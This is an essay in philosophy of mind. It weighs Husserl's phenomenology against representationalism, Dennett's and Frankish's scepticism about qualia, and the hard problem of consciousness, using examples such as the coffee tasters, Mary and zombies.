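Many representationalists hope to explain consciousness in physical terms, first by showing that what an experience is like depends on its content and then explaining content causally. Tye illustrates the second step with a speedometer. When the speedometer works as designed, it reads 60 if and only if the car is travelling at 60 miles an hour, and because it is. A reading of 60 therefore represents that speed even when somebody has disconnected the speedometer from the wheels and moved the needle to 60. Tye suggests that our senses represent colours in roughly this way.

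Husserl denied that the directedness of experience is a causal relation. Someone who hallucinates a cup has an experience directed at a cup, although no cup is there to cause it. This is a problem for a theory on which an experience must be about whatever is causing it at the time. Tye's theory avoids the problem because it holds that an experience is about whatever would cause such an experience if the senses were working normally.

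A better objection is that nothing appears to a speedometer, however accurately it tracks the speed of the car. Philip Woodward argues that causal relations alone cannot make one thing about another. Husserl could accept that light from the tree causes Eloise to see it and still deny that this makes her experience a seeing *of* the tree. Her eyes and the light are also causes of her experience, but she sees neither. Tye would answer that the right causes, combined with the right effects on belief and desire, are enough. Husserl's descriptions show that Tye has to explain how the tree comes to appear to Eloise from one side, with a back that she does not see, but they do not prove him wrong.

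The dispute about causation separates Husserl from Tye, but not from every representationalist. David Chalmers, for example, holds that experiences represent in a special phenomenal way that cannot be reduced to functional or causal roles.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Tye holds that Eloise's experience has its felt character because of what it represents. Some philosophers reverse this explanation and hold that her experience is about a tree because of its felt character. They appeal to *phenomenal intentionality*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines as intentionality that consists in, or arises from, what an experience is like. Most proponents add that all other intentionality depends at least partly on this kind, including that of a sleeping person's belief that grass is green.

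In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that felt character alone fixes the conditions under which an experience is accurate. They imagined *phenomenal duplicates*, two beings whose experiences feel exactly alike throughout their lives. One might be a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. Suppose each seems to see a picture hanging crooked. Each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there, and each duplicate would check in the same way, perhaps by seeming to hold a level against the frame.

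*Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* raises two problems for this argument and answers both with ideas from Husserl. The first is that beings who check their experiences in the same way might still have experiences with different accuracy conditions. For example, a woman might seem to see a sphere while a brain scan shows activity only in an area that processes cubes. A philosopher who trusted the scan could say that the woman's experience represents a cube and that she is wrong about how to check it.

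The proposed solution is to consider *fulfilment conditions* instead, meaning whatever would fulfil a perceiver's expectations, such as her expectations about the back of an apple. A brain scan cannot show that she was anticipating something else, because the content is whatever she would count as its fulfilment. This closes the gap, but the drawback is that fulfilment, unlike accuracy, is a match between one experience and the next rather than between experience and reality. A brain in a vat could have its expectations fulfilled without ever encountering an apple.

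The second problem comes from Andrew Bailey and Bradley Richards, who argued in 2014 that felt character can ground content only if the two always vary together. But if they do, a representationalist can say that content grounds felt character instead. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* answers with Husserl's account of how sensations come to present a thing in space. Suppose someone moves her gaze along the edges of a square. Each view leads her to expect another, and her felt eye movements connect the views in a regular order, so if her eyes keep moving in the same direction, she expects the next corner to come into view. Together, the visual sensations and felt movements produce a pattern of expectation and fulfilment in which a square appears, though neither is about a square on its own.

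This is an attractive account of why felt movement matters to sight, and it puts kinaesthetic sensations to better use than refuting weak representationalism. It is less successful at showing that felt character comes first. To expect the next corner is already to be directed at something not yet given, so the explanation may assume a simple form of the directedness it was meant to explain. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* replies that the most basic expectations arise from the interplay of the sensations and do not exist before it, but also says it is not trying to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional. Without such a reduction, it is unclear why felt character should come first.

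If "felt character" means sensation, Husserl's texts also count against giving it priority. He imagines a consciousness that has all our sensations but sees no houses, which would have felt character without directedness. The view that felt character has priority suits him better if what an experience is like includes the way its parts belong together. Walsh (2017), in *Motivation and Horizon*, reads him this way, arguing that the horizon gives experience its directedness and that we feel the way experience "hangs together". On that reading, Eloise's anticipation of the back of the tree is part of what seeing its front is like.

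Kinkaid (2024), in *Husserl and the marks of the mental*, calls Husserl an "inseparatist", in contrast to philosophers who treat directedness and felt character as independent. The label fits Husserl's view of perception and thought, but not his early view of pain and dizziness. Being an inseparatist does not require him to choose between Horgan and Tye. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, representationalism and phenomenal intentionality conflict only if each is meant as a reduction, because felt character and directedness cannot each be reduced to the other. Husserl attempted neither reduction. *Phenomenality and Intentionality* (2018) argues that the relation between directedness and felt character has to be studied through the experience of time. The three-tone melody suggests why, since the listener's retention of the D is both directed at the D and part of what hearing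 the E is like.

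## Does phenomenology study private qualities by introspection?

Harman and Block each examined their own experience and reported opposite results, which raises the question of how far to trust such reports. Dennett (1988) argued in *Quining Qualia* that people know much less about the qualities of their experience than they suppose, and concluded that there are no qualia. He also dismissed Husserl's phenomenology as unreliable introspection. These are separate objections, because a philosopher could study experience without believing in qualia as Dennett defined them.

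### The coffee tasters

Dennett took qualia to be properties of mental states with four features. They are *ineffable*, because nobody can say exactly how coffee tastes to them, and *private*, because nobody else can check. They are also *intrinsic*, and the person who has them apprehends them *directly*, without needing evidence. Dennett accepted that people have conscious experiences with properties, but he denied that any of those properties are special in these ways.

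His best-known example concerns two tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to make sure that Maxwell House coffee always tastes the same. Both loved the coffee when they started, but six years later neither does. Chase says the coffee tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his tasting equipment.

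Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed without his noticing, as when someone revisits her old classroom and is surprised by how small the desks are, because her idea of a normal size has grown with her. Each man knows that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't. But his liking depends both on how the coffee tastes to him and on how he judges that taste, and he cannot separate the two by taking another sip.

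Other people can test such reports up to a point. If Chase cannot re-identify a coffee in a blind tasting after a few minutes, he should not be trusted about a taste from six years ago. But Dennett thought that such tests could settle only extreme cases. Suppose a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and Chase gradually adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and passes every test. Sugar may taste as it used to, or it may still taste salty while his memory of sweetness has changed to match. Even if physiologists traced the adjustment to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones, they would not know whether the quale came before or after the comparison, and they could not rely on Chase's report to find out, because its accuracy is in question.

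Perhaps Chase should not have separated the taste from his reaction. His wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might similarly say that he never came to like the taste of his first sip, because beer now tastes different to him. Dennett argues that believers in qualia therefore face a dilemma. If qualia include our reactions, they depend on how we respond and so are not intrinsic. If they are separate from our reactions, we can be as wrong about whether they have changed as about whether a room has got warmer. He thinks that our everyday notion of "that taste" was never definite enough to decide between the two.

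The argument seriously weakens C. I. Lewis's account, on which qualia are recognisable and repeatable. Conscious Entities' *The Ego Tunnel pt 1* (2009) summarises a related argument about colours by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Someone who sees two very similar greens together can tell them apart, but if she later sees one of them again, she cannot identify which it is. She therefore has no recognisable quality that goes with that shade every time.

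A believer in qualia can give up the claim about recognition and say only that Chase knows how the coffee tastes to him now, even if he is wrong about how it tasted six years ago. Dennett objects that "I know how it is with me right now" is empty if nothing follows from it about which taster's story is true. But a judgement about the present need not be empty. When the woman with the two greens judges that they look different to her, she is judging more than that things seem to her as they seem. So Dennett shows that we do not have the secure knowledge of qualia that many philosophers claimed, and he makes it reasonable to ask for other evidence that narrow qualia exist. He does not show that there are none, since a quality could be intrinsic even if its owner remembered it badly.

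Dennett himself accepts much of the broad sense. A birdwatcher who has only read that an osprey gives short, sharp whistles learns something when she first hears one. Dennett grants that the sound is ineffable in practice, because her ear picks up more detail than any description could convey. He also grants that it is private in a sense, because her ear may respond differently from other people's, though experimenters could discover this. What she can describe can also change. Most people who pluck the low string of a guitar hear one unanalysable sound. If they then touch the string lightly over the octave fret and pluck it, they hear a higher tone, and when they pluck the open string again they can pick out that tone within the sound.

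Dennett remarks in a note that one could avoid the puzzle by speaking only of public tastes, such as the taste of Maxwell House that both men agree has stayed the same. Husserl would have placed that taste in the lifeworld, and the example does not undermine it.

### Are qualia an illusion?

Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) develops Dennett's view into a research programme. Suppose someone appears to move a spoon by thought alone. Scientists could accept that he does it and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force that explains it, or deny it and look for the trick. *Illusionists* take the third approach to the felt qualities of experience, which Frankish calls phenomenal properties. They hold that introspection gives people a simplified and distorted view of complicated brain states, which people mistake for awareness of a simple inner quality. Frankish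 compares this to an example from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, an ungainly object built by Richard Gregory that looks like an impossible solid triangle from exactly the right angle.

Frankish defends strong illusionism, which denies that experiences have felt qualities at all. He distinguishes it from weak illusionism, which accepts felt qualities but denies that they are ineffable, intrinsic or private. The story of Chase and Sanborn supports the weak view much more than the strong one, because coffee could still taste of something to both men even if the taste had none of Dennett's four features. Frankish doubts that weak illusionists can say what remains of a felt quality without these features. The coffee drinker who rejects narrow qualia could answer that what remains is how the coffee seems to her, with its bitterness and heat.

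Galen Strawson objects that an illusion of experience is impossible, because if something seems a certain way to someone, she is already having an experience. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that he uses "illusion" in a functional sense. To be under an illusion is to react as one would if the thing were real, which includes being inclined to believe in it. He also insists that he does not deny conscious experience or pain, only that they have an "irreducibly subjective" side, which no one but the person having them could know.

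This makes the view consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a toothache involves more than reactions to a damaged tooth. The view also does not contradict Husserl's descriptions. Frankish mentions an "outward-looking" illusionism, on which vision misrepresents objects as having colours of a kind that nothing has. Someone who held this could agree with Husserl that the red appears on the apple and still deny that the apple has it. That denial concerns what is real, a question the epoché sets aside.

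### The charge of introspection

*Killing the straw man* (Zahavi, 2007) reports that Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), described Husserl as having tried to base philosophy on "a special technique of introspection". Dennett compared this attempt with the introspective psychology of Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener, and complained that phenomenologists had never found a single method they could all accept. He thought that people who introspect observe very little and mostly theorise, so they easily make things up without realising it.

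Dennett's alternative is *heterophenomenology*, the study of other people's experience from the outside. The researcher records what people say about their experiences and works out what they believe about them. She does not assume that the beliefs are true, just as an anthropologist can describe a people's gods without believing in them. She then asks whether anything in their brains matches what they say. Dennett called this suspension of judgment about people's beliefs a third-person version of Husserl's epoché.

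Metzinger went further in *Being No One* (2003) and concluded that phenomenology is impossible. Scientists obtain data by public procedures that their colleagues can criticise and repeat. But Metzinger held that if one person says a certain blue is the purest anyone can perceive, and another says it has a slight green hue, there is no way to settle their dispute.

Zahavi replies that phenomenologists do not make claims of this sort. *Logical Investigations* includes an attack on the idea that logic is a branch of psychology, a theory of parts and wholes, and an account of pictures. Later phenomenologists criticised the book at length, but Zahavi knows of none who rejected Husserl's position by appealing to better introspection. Husserl angrily denied that he was reviving introspection. Zahavi says that to describe how tasting wine differs from tasting water, we attend to how the wine and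 the water appear to us and do not need to look inwards.

According to Zahavi, phenomenologists look for structures that belong to any experience of a certain kind. He says they are not trying to establish what a particular person is experiencing at the moment and have no interest in qualia understood as "purely individual data". For instance, people can agree that the woman at the table sees the die from one side even if they don't know exactly how its white looks to her.

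Zahavi also rejects Dennett's reason for staying neutral about whether people have the experiences they report, which is that people are sometimes wrong about their own minds. Zahavi replies that mammograms are sometimes wrong too, yet doctors don't stay neutral about whether breast cancer exists. This is a good reply to an argument from error alone, but the comparison is imperfect because a doctor can check a doubtful mammogram with a biopsy. A phenomenologist also needs a way to check a doubtful description, and Husserl proposed one.

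### Varying an example

*Eidetic variation*, from the Greek *eidos* (form or essence), is Husserl's method for finding the structures that every experience or object of a certain kind must have. According to Belt (2021), in *Eidetic Variation*, one begins with an example, changes its features freely in imagination, and tries to grasp what stays the same. According to Lohmar (2005), in *Die phänomenologische Methode der Wesensschau und ihre Präzisierung als eidetische Variation*, the method starts from the everyday ability to recognise what different things have in common, but has to be refined before phenomenologists can use it. Lohmar follows its development from *Logical Investigations* to Husserl's 1925 lectures on psychology.

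Husserl's standard example is the relation between colour and extension, or spatial spread. If you imagine a red tablecloth, you can make it green, give it stripes or cut it down to a single thread, and you will still be imagining a coloured thing. But if you try to keep the colour while shrinking the area it covers to nothing, the colour disappears too. Husserl concluded that a colour we see must be spread out in space. The converse is false, because a blind carpenter can feel the length and breadth of a plank without being aware of any colour.

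A red star is a harder case because it looks like a point. But it still looks like a tiny spot in a certain part of the sky, and it is difficult to imagine seeing its redness without seeing it somewhere. Perhaps the claim should be that a seen colour needs a place and at least a minimal size.

This result does not depend on the exact shade. Two people whose colours were inverted relative to each other would both find that they could not separate colour from extension. Metzinger's two observers could likewise still disagree about the green tint while agreeing that any blue they see covers some area. Metzinger and Walde similarly write that nobody can experience a hue without saturation and brightness. One can therefore say something general about colour experience without settling disputes about individual shades.

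*Is it worth a strong defence of Husserl's Method of Free Variation?* reports two common objections to the method, one of which is that it is circular. To vary a colour in imagination, you have to know which of the imagined cases are still colours, so you seem to need to know the essence of colour before you begin. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because people can often sort examples correctly before they can say what the examples have in common. For example, native speakers recognise grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar.

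The other objection is that the method produces only inductive generalisations. You have tried a limited number of variations, and you may have overlooked one that would refute your conclusion. For colour and extension, Husserl could reply that you understand why there is no counterexample, since a seen colour with no area would have nowhere to appear. This reply is less convincing for complicated experiences such as remembering or understanding another person, where you may fail to find a counterexample because you lack imagination. But someone else can then suggest a case you missed, as the red star was suggested here. This is a public check of the kind Metzinger said was lacking, though much looser than measurement.

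### For-me-ness

Some phenomenologists believe that all experiences share one feature. Zahavi and Kriegel (2015), in *For-Me-Ness*, compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. One is a perception and the other a memory, and their objects differ, but in both cases there is something it is like *for you* to have the experience. Barbieri (2022), in *The Debate on the Problem of For-Me-Ness*, explains the idea as the claim that I am aware of my conscious states in a special first-personal way, and do not merely have them.

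Zahavi and Kriegel hold that *for-me-ness* makes a difference to what every conscious experience is like. This is a stronger claim than that an experience must occur in someone, just as riding needs a rider, which everybody can agree on.

Zahavi and Kriegel hold that for-me-ness is a constant aspect of how a person experiences things, not an additional quality that she experiences. Tasting lemon and smelling mint differ in their qualities, but on their view both are experiences *for* the person who has them. For this reason, they think it does not count against them that Hume looked for a self and found only perceptions. Jesse Prinz has argued more recently that no "I" appears among the qualities of experience, and they reply that they never said it was one of those qualities.

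This reply avoids Hume's objection but makes for-me-ness hard to find, because if every experience has it, nobody can notice it by comparing an experience that has it with one that lacks it. Zahavi and Kriegel instead compare conscious seeing with unconscious processing. A person with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, can respond to things she is not aware of seeing. Her brain may represent a lemon's colour and shape as accurately as the brain of someone who consciously sees it, but the lemon does not appear to her. According to Zahavi and Kriegel, conscious perception presents the lemon *to* someone, and this is for-me-ness in its minimal form.

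The comparison shows that conscious seeing differs from blindsight, but not obviously that the words "for me" identify an aspect of conscious seeing beyond its being conscious. If they do not, the claim that every conscious experience has for-me-ness is true but barely informative.

Some people with schizophrenia complain that other people have put thoughts into their minds. Metzinger takes this to show that a conscious thought can lack "mineness". Zahavi and Kriegel answer that a patient who complains of such a thought knows that it is occurring in her own mind, not somebody else's. She does not feel that she produced it, but she is still aware of having it. Their answer seems right, and it again makes for-me-ness very thin, since a thought can have it even when the person says that the thought is not hers.

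*I Me Mine* (Guillot, 2016) argues that philosophers have confused three ideas: being aware of one's experience, being aware of oneself, and being aware of the experience as one's own. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (2018), Zahavi replies that he does not think ordinary experience includes the last two as Guillot defines them. He identifies a minimal "self" with the first-personal character of experience, so he thinks being aware of an experience already involves being aware of a self in this thin sense. He concedes that much of the disagreement between those who accept a self and those who reject one is "verbal rather than substantial".

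### When phenomenologists disagree

Zahavi's reply succeeds against Metzinger's example. Anyone who can imagine colours can test the claim that a seen colour has extension, which is not a report about one person's blue. But this does not show that phenomenologists avoid introspection. In *Husserlian Phenomenology as a Kind of Introspection*, Gutland (2018) tests Husserl's method against six features that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel ascribes to introspection, and argues that the method is a kind of introspection. Zahavi thinks this conclusion follows only if "introspection" means any study of consciousness that takes the first-person perspective seriously.

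Whether phenomenology is called introspection matters less than how phenomenologists support their claims. A student who follows a geometrical proof has to see for herself that each step holds, but she is not reporting on her inner life. Eidetic variation can be like this when the example is simple. But a reader learns what seeing a colour is like from her own experience, and she has to describe that experience correctly. The more a claim depends on such descriptions, the more it is open to Dennett's worry that people confuse what they find with what they expect to find.

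Phenomenologists have disagreed about what reflection reveals, including whether anyone can find hyletic data. These disputes concern the structure of experience in general, so Zahavi cannot set them aside as he does the dispute about the greenish blue. He can fairly say that universal agreement is too much to ask, and that Dennett's own method has not achieved it either. But phenomenologists have said too little about how to carry out the epoché in practice, a subject that Thompson and Zahavi call "strangely neglected". Without an agreed way of training observers, it is hard to know whether someone who fails to find hyletic data or for-me-ness has looked badly or whether there is nothing to find.

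This difficulty affects some claims much less than others. Someone who doubts that we experience a die as having hidden sides can turn it and see whether a blank face surprises her. Someone who doubts that colour needs extension can try to imagine colour without it. But there is no comparable test for whether a person's experience contains unnoticed sensations or an unvarying awareness of itself. Dennett's distrust of introspection still has force against claims of this kind, even though phenomenologists are not trying to catalogue private qualities.

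## Does the lifeworld answer the hard problem of consciousness?

Dennett's distrust of introspection hardly applies to the smell of ammonia, which nobody needs training to notice. The difficulty is explaining why there is a smell. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who knows the structure of the ammonia molecule and can calculate every change it causes in a person's nose and nerves. According to Broad, the archangel still could not work out that these changes come with a smell, let alone that particular one, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him. *How Could Husserl's Theory of the Bodily Self-Constitution of the Ego Help* (Marosan, 2024) traces the modern form of the problem back at least to this passage.

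### Mary, zombies and the explanatory gap

Chalmers (1995) gave the problem its present name in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He called it "easy" to explain how a person tells ammonia from other gases, reports the smell or turns away, though he expected the work to take another century or two. Scientists explain such abilities by finding a mechanism that performs them. The *hard problem* is to explain why experience accompanies any of this. Genetics has no such problem, because a gene is just whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on. Once biologists had shown how DNA does this, nobody could sensibly ask why DNA was also a gene. Chalmers denies that the experience of smelling ammonia is, in the same way, just whatever makes people turn away from the gas.

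Frank Jackson's 1982 argument is about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red when she sees her first ripe tomato. If she already knew all the physical facts, and what she learns is a further fact, then some facts are not physical.

In this debate, a *zombie* is a creature physically identical to a person but without any experience. It would complain about the smell of ammonia but smell nothing. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a creature without contradiction, and that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, and physicalism is false.

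Joseph Levine drew a more cautious conclusion in 1983. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he holds that a good explanation lets us deduce what it explains. Someone who knows that lightning is an electrical discharge, and knows the state of the atmosphere, can deduce that there was lightning. But nobody can deduce from a description of a brain, however detailed, that its owner smells anything. Levine called this gap in our understanding the *explanatory gap*. It does not by itself show that the smell is non-physical. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, notes that arguments of this kind against materialism infer a gap in what there is from a gap in what we can know. Critics often resist that inference, for instance by saying that Mary only comes to know an old fact in a new way.

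### What physics leaves out

Husserl died long before this debate, but the *Crisis* contains most of what one needs to diagnose it. In §66, Husserl described physics as the result of an abstraction. A firm that ships a painting needs to know its size and weight, and can ignore what it depicts. Physicists likewise attend only to the bodily aspect of everything in the lifeworld. Husserl had no objection to this, but he thought that scientists had mistaken the bodily aspect for the whole thing and assigned the rest to a mind attached to the body. Psychologists were left to study this "other side" as if it were a second thing. Husserl replied that "abstracta are not 'substances'". In the painting example, the weight and the subject are not two objects that have to be joined.

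On this diagnosis, chemistry leaves out the smell of ammonia for the same reason that a street plan leaves out hills. A cyclist cannot deduce from the plan that a street is steep, however accurate the plan is. She should conclude that the plan leaves out heights, not that there is a gap between the hill and the street.

Some philosophers of science made the omission a rule. *The Shocking Non Sequitur* (Schoettle, 2008) quotes Rudolf Carnap's claim that every scientific statement can be turned into a "structure statement", which describes things only by their properties and relations within a structure. Carnap regarded anything one can only point to as "in the final analysis, subjective". If Mary's textbooks were written by this rule, she could not have learned from them what red looks like.

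Husserl could therefore agree that Mary learns something but deny that she discovers an extra property of her own mind, because she learns how tomatoes look. He could also agree that zombies are conceivable, since a body as physicists describe it already contains no experience. He even accepted Levine's point about deduction. Trizio (2011), in *Husserl and the Mind–Body Problem*, quotes a 1910–11 lecture course in which Husserl said that the essences of thinking and of extension have "nothing to do with one another".

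This is a good answer to anyone who infers from these arguments that a person is made of two things, but it does not help physicalists. A street plan leaves out something about the town, and if physics leaves out colours and smells in the same way, even a complete physics would not describe the whole world. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), Chalmers writes that we must revise our conception of either consciousness or nature. Husserl, like Chalmers, revises the conception of nature, whereas illusionists revise that of consciousness.

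The diagnosis also applies more to the qualities we perceive than to our experience of perceiving them. Husserl can restore the red to the tomato and the smell to the ammonia, as qualities these things have for creatures like us. Chalmers will still ask why things look red or smell sharp to any creature at all. The coffee drinker who rejects narrow qualia faces this question too, since she agrees that there is something it is like to taste coffee.

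### Husserl's criticism of naturalism

Asked in this way, the question assumes that there are bodies first, and that some of them also have experiences. Trizio points out that even Nagel's phrase "something that it is like to be that organism" assumes that experience belongs to an organism in nature, and the epoché suspends that assumption. Husserl thought that philosophers who start from this assumption usually accept *naturalism*. Marosan explains that Husserl used the word for the view that nature is the only reality and that the natural sciences are the only legitimate way to study anything, including people. Husserl was criticizing a philosophical claim about the natural sciences, and did not think the sciences themselves were mistaken.

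One of Husserl's objections is that naturalists treat minds as a kind of body. Two identical billiard balls are distinct because they are in different places, and each is the ball it is partly because of how it behaves when hit. In §62 of the *Crisis*, Husserl argued that neither its place nor its effects make a self the particular self it is. A self has a place in the world only indirectly, through the body it moves and feels.

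Another objection is that naturalism undermines the sciences it appeals to. Husserl wrote that we learn nothing about "reason and unreason" from a science of mere bodies. If one chemist accepts a result because the evidence supports it, and another accepts it because he is tired, only the first has a good reason. If nothing is real except what physicists describe, this difference is not real either, and chemistry loses its authority. Willard, in *How Naturalism Makes Knowledge of Knowledge Impossible*, traces this argument to an article Husserl published in 1911. The argument works against anyone who accepts only the vocabulary of physics, but many naturalists also accept psychology and hope to explain good reasoning as the work of a reliable brain. Husserl would have to show them that reliability is not enough, perhaps by pointing out that a thermometer can be reliable without having reasons.

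Husserl's followers also raise problems for physicalism beyond the usual examples of tastes and colours. Marbach (2010), in *Is There a Metaphysics of Consciousness Without a Phenomenology of Consciousness?*, argues that acts such as remembering contain "non-actual experiencing". When Mary remembers her first tomato, her memory involves a seeing that is not going on now, and it is hard to say which present event in her brain that seeing could be. A physicalist can answer that Mary's brain represents the earlier seeing, but then needs a physical account of representation, which was the point at issue between Husserl and Tye.

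Trizio bases a reply to the hard problem on *Ideas III*, where Husserl divided nature into three *regions*: material things, living bodies that feel, and minds. People know each in a different way. They perceive a stone, feel warmth in their own hands, and become aware of their thoughts by reflecting. Trizio argues that no physical experiment could lead anyone to give up the concept of a mind, because such experiments provide evidence only about material things. In his view, this concept is unlike that of phlogiston, a substance chemists invoked to explain burning until experiments led them to give it up. He concludes that there is no scientific reason why some bodies have experiences. Scientists can discover when experience occurs, and phenomenologists can describe how a body comes to appear to us as one that feels, but he says there is nothing hidden to find beyond that.

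Trizio calls this a solution, but it is a reason to drop the question. Dropping it can be defensible, since physicists also accept laws that they cannot derive from anything deeper, and Chalmers himself proposes to treat experience as fundamental. But gravitation applies to all bodies, while experience seems to depend on brains and not on livers, and it is reasonable to ask why. Having two ways of knowing also does not imply that there are two things to know. Husserl's own example of one hand touching the other suggests the opposite, since a person can feel her hand from within and also touch that same hand like any other object.

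### From the felt body to the brain

Marosan wants to bridge the gap rather than drop the question. Scientists usually start from outside experience. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, for example, begin with nervous systems of a certain complexity and look for a causal chain that leads to experience. Marosan proposes to begin with experience, which Husserl had described as embodied throughout, and work outwards. He strengthens Husserl's view, claiming that every conscious experience refers to a physical, bodily basis that carries it.

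Susan Hurley and Alva Noë distinguish the question of why a brain process comes with one experiential quality rather than another from the question of why it comes with any at all. Husserl's account of the moving body helps with the first question. Looking at a die differs from touching it partly because a person can change how the die looks, but not how it feels, by leaning to one side or shutting her eyes. But this does not explain why there is anything it is like to look at the die or touch it.

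Marosan's approach also does not get as far as the brain. A dreamer may feel her legs moving as she runs down a street, while her actual legs lie still in bed. She experiences herself as having a body, but nothing in the dream shows her that she has a brain, which people had to learn about from wounds and dissections.

### Goff's conscious matter

The philosopher Philip Goff tells nearly the same story about Galileo as Husserl did. In *A Post-Galilean Paradigm* (2019), Goff says that if Galileo returned today, he would not be surprised that physical science cannot explain consciousness, because he designed physical science to deal with quantities. *Galileo's Error* (2019), also by Goff, reduces the difficulty to two premises: natural science is essentially quantitative, and nobody can explain qualities in terms of quantities. Husserl could have accepted both premises, but Goff goes on to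 defend *panpsychism*, the view that consciousness is present throughout matter.

The different conclusion comes from a premise that Goff takes from Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Physicists, he argues, tell us only what matter does. To say that an electron has mass is to say that it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a king moves, but not what it is made of. Goff assumes that an electron, too, must have an *intrinsic nature*, something that it is apart from what it does. In his view, physics leaves out both this intrinsic nature and consciousness, and he proposes that consciousness is the intrinsic nature of matter.

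Husserl would have denied that there was a hole. In §62 he described a body as the bearer of its causal properties, and wrote that without causality a body would lose its meaning as a body. The chess king partly supports him. We find out that it is wooden by looking at the grain, feeling how light it is or putting it in water, so its being wooden is not separate from how it looks and behaves. For Husserl, what physicists leave out is the look, feel and smell of things, which we already perceive.

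Goff could reply that if an electron is only a set of effects on other particles, and those particles are only sets of effects on others, nobody has yet said what has these effects. Husserl cannot answer that matter is coloured or scented in itself, because he held that colours and smells are relative to perceivers. He has to argue instead that it makes no sense to ask what things are like apart from any possible experience. Someone who finds the question reasonable has a reason to follow Goff, but must then explain how the experiences of countless particles could add up to one person's smelling ammonia.

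From Husserl's point of view, Goff also corrects only half of Galileo's mistake. He returns qualities to the physical world by returning consciousness to it, so red remains a quality of experiences. Even if a tomato's particles are conscious, their consciousness is presumably not the red that a shopper sees on the tomato's skin.

### Qualia as abstractions

Husserl said that physicists abstract from the lifeworld. Riss (2026) argues in *Reframing Qualia* that philosophers who talk about qualia are abstracting too, though Riss relies mainly on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the German philosopher Werner Stegmaier rather than on Husserl. An apple, for example, has a reddish sheen that shifts with the light. On Riss's account, the sheen stands out within a single *phenomenal field*, the organised whole of what is present to someone, as a wave stands out from the sea. It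 also helps the person who sees it tell whether the apple is fit to eat. A philosopher who speaks of "the quale red" considers only how the sheen looks, while a scientist considers only what it does for the person. Riss argues that the explanatory gap arises because both have left out what connected the sheen's look to its function.

Riss borrows a case of two teachers counting the students at a school to show that sound descriptions can fail to fit together. One counts the names on the register and the other counts those who come to class, so they get different totals although neither has made a mistake. But a list of the enrolled students who stay away would completely explain the difference. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how the smell of ammonia and the activity of the nerves both arise from a common field.

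Riss also denies that qualia could vary while everything else stayed the same. In Chalmers's *fading qualia* case, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with chips that do the same work, and we imagine her experience fading while she behaves as before. Riss objects that the person would lose the differences she uses to find her way about, so her behaviour would break down. Chalmers himself used the case to argue that her experience would not fade. But Riss's objection assumes that the person can use a difference only if she experiences it. People with blindsight respond to some things they are not aware of seeing, so this assumption needs an argument.

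Some physicalists also trace the gap to the way we think. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* reports their view that we have special concepts for our own experiences, and that science can explain in physical terms why we have them. These concepts would make us find a gap even if experience were entirely physical. Explaining how the gap arose therefore does not favour Husserl or Riss unless they can also show that the physicalists' explanation is wrong.

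### Anaesthetics and brain injuries

A history of how physicists came to leave colours out of their descriptions of the world, or of how philosophers came to isolate them, does not explain why changes in the brain change what people experience. When an anaesthetist injects a drug, the patient feels nothing within a minute or so. An injury to a certain part of the brain can leave someone seeing only shades of grey. These things would happen even if Galileo had never lived and nobody had ever thought of qualia.

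Chalmers counted the difference between waking and sleeping among the easy problems because he defined being awake by what an organism can do. Anaesthesia shows that what a patient can do may not reveal what she feels. Occasionally a patient wakes during an operation while a muscle relaxant still paralyses her, and she feels pain but cannot move. Explaining why she cannot move would not explain how anaesthesia, when it works, prevents pain.

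Husserl knew that the body affects the mind, and in the *Crisis* he called research into such correlations "quite indispensable". In §55 he mentioned dreamless sleep and loss of consciousness, and treated them as events in the world whose meaning phenomenologists have to clarify. They might describe how a patient learns that she was unconscious under anaesthetic. The clock has gone from nine to eleven, she has a new bandage, and a nurse tells her that the operation is over. This description may be accurate, but it does not explain why the anaesthetic made her unconscious.

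Husserl would have answered that no natural science explains anything in the full sense. "To deduce is not to explain", he wrote in the same section, because the only true explanation shows how things come to have the meaning they have for us. If he was right, Levine was wrong to treat a failure of deduction as a failure of explanation. But Husserl's standard is too strict. A pharmacologist who shows which nerve cells a drug silences has explained something about why the patient felt no pain, even if she cannot say why there was any feeling when those cells were active. Although the lifeworld gives us a reason not to expect to deduce experience from physics, it does not explain why experience depends on the brain.

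### The paradox of subjectivity

To the surgeon, the patient is one of the things in the operating theatre, but until the anaesthetic took effect, the surgeon, the lamp and the table also appeared to the patient. In §53 of the *Crisis*, Husserl called this the *paradox of human subjectivity*: each of us is a subject for the world and also an object in it. His own theory made the paradox worse, because if the world gets its meaning through human experience, and human beings are a small part of the world, then a part seems to constitute the whole, including itself. Husserl wrote that the subjective part "swallows up, so to speak, the whole world". He allowed that a religious believer might be satisfied with the thought that God made us this way, but held that a philosopher has to understand how it is possible.

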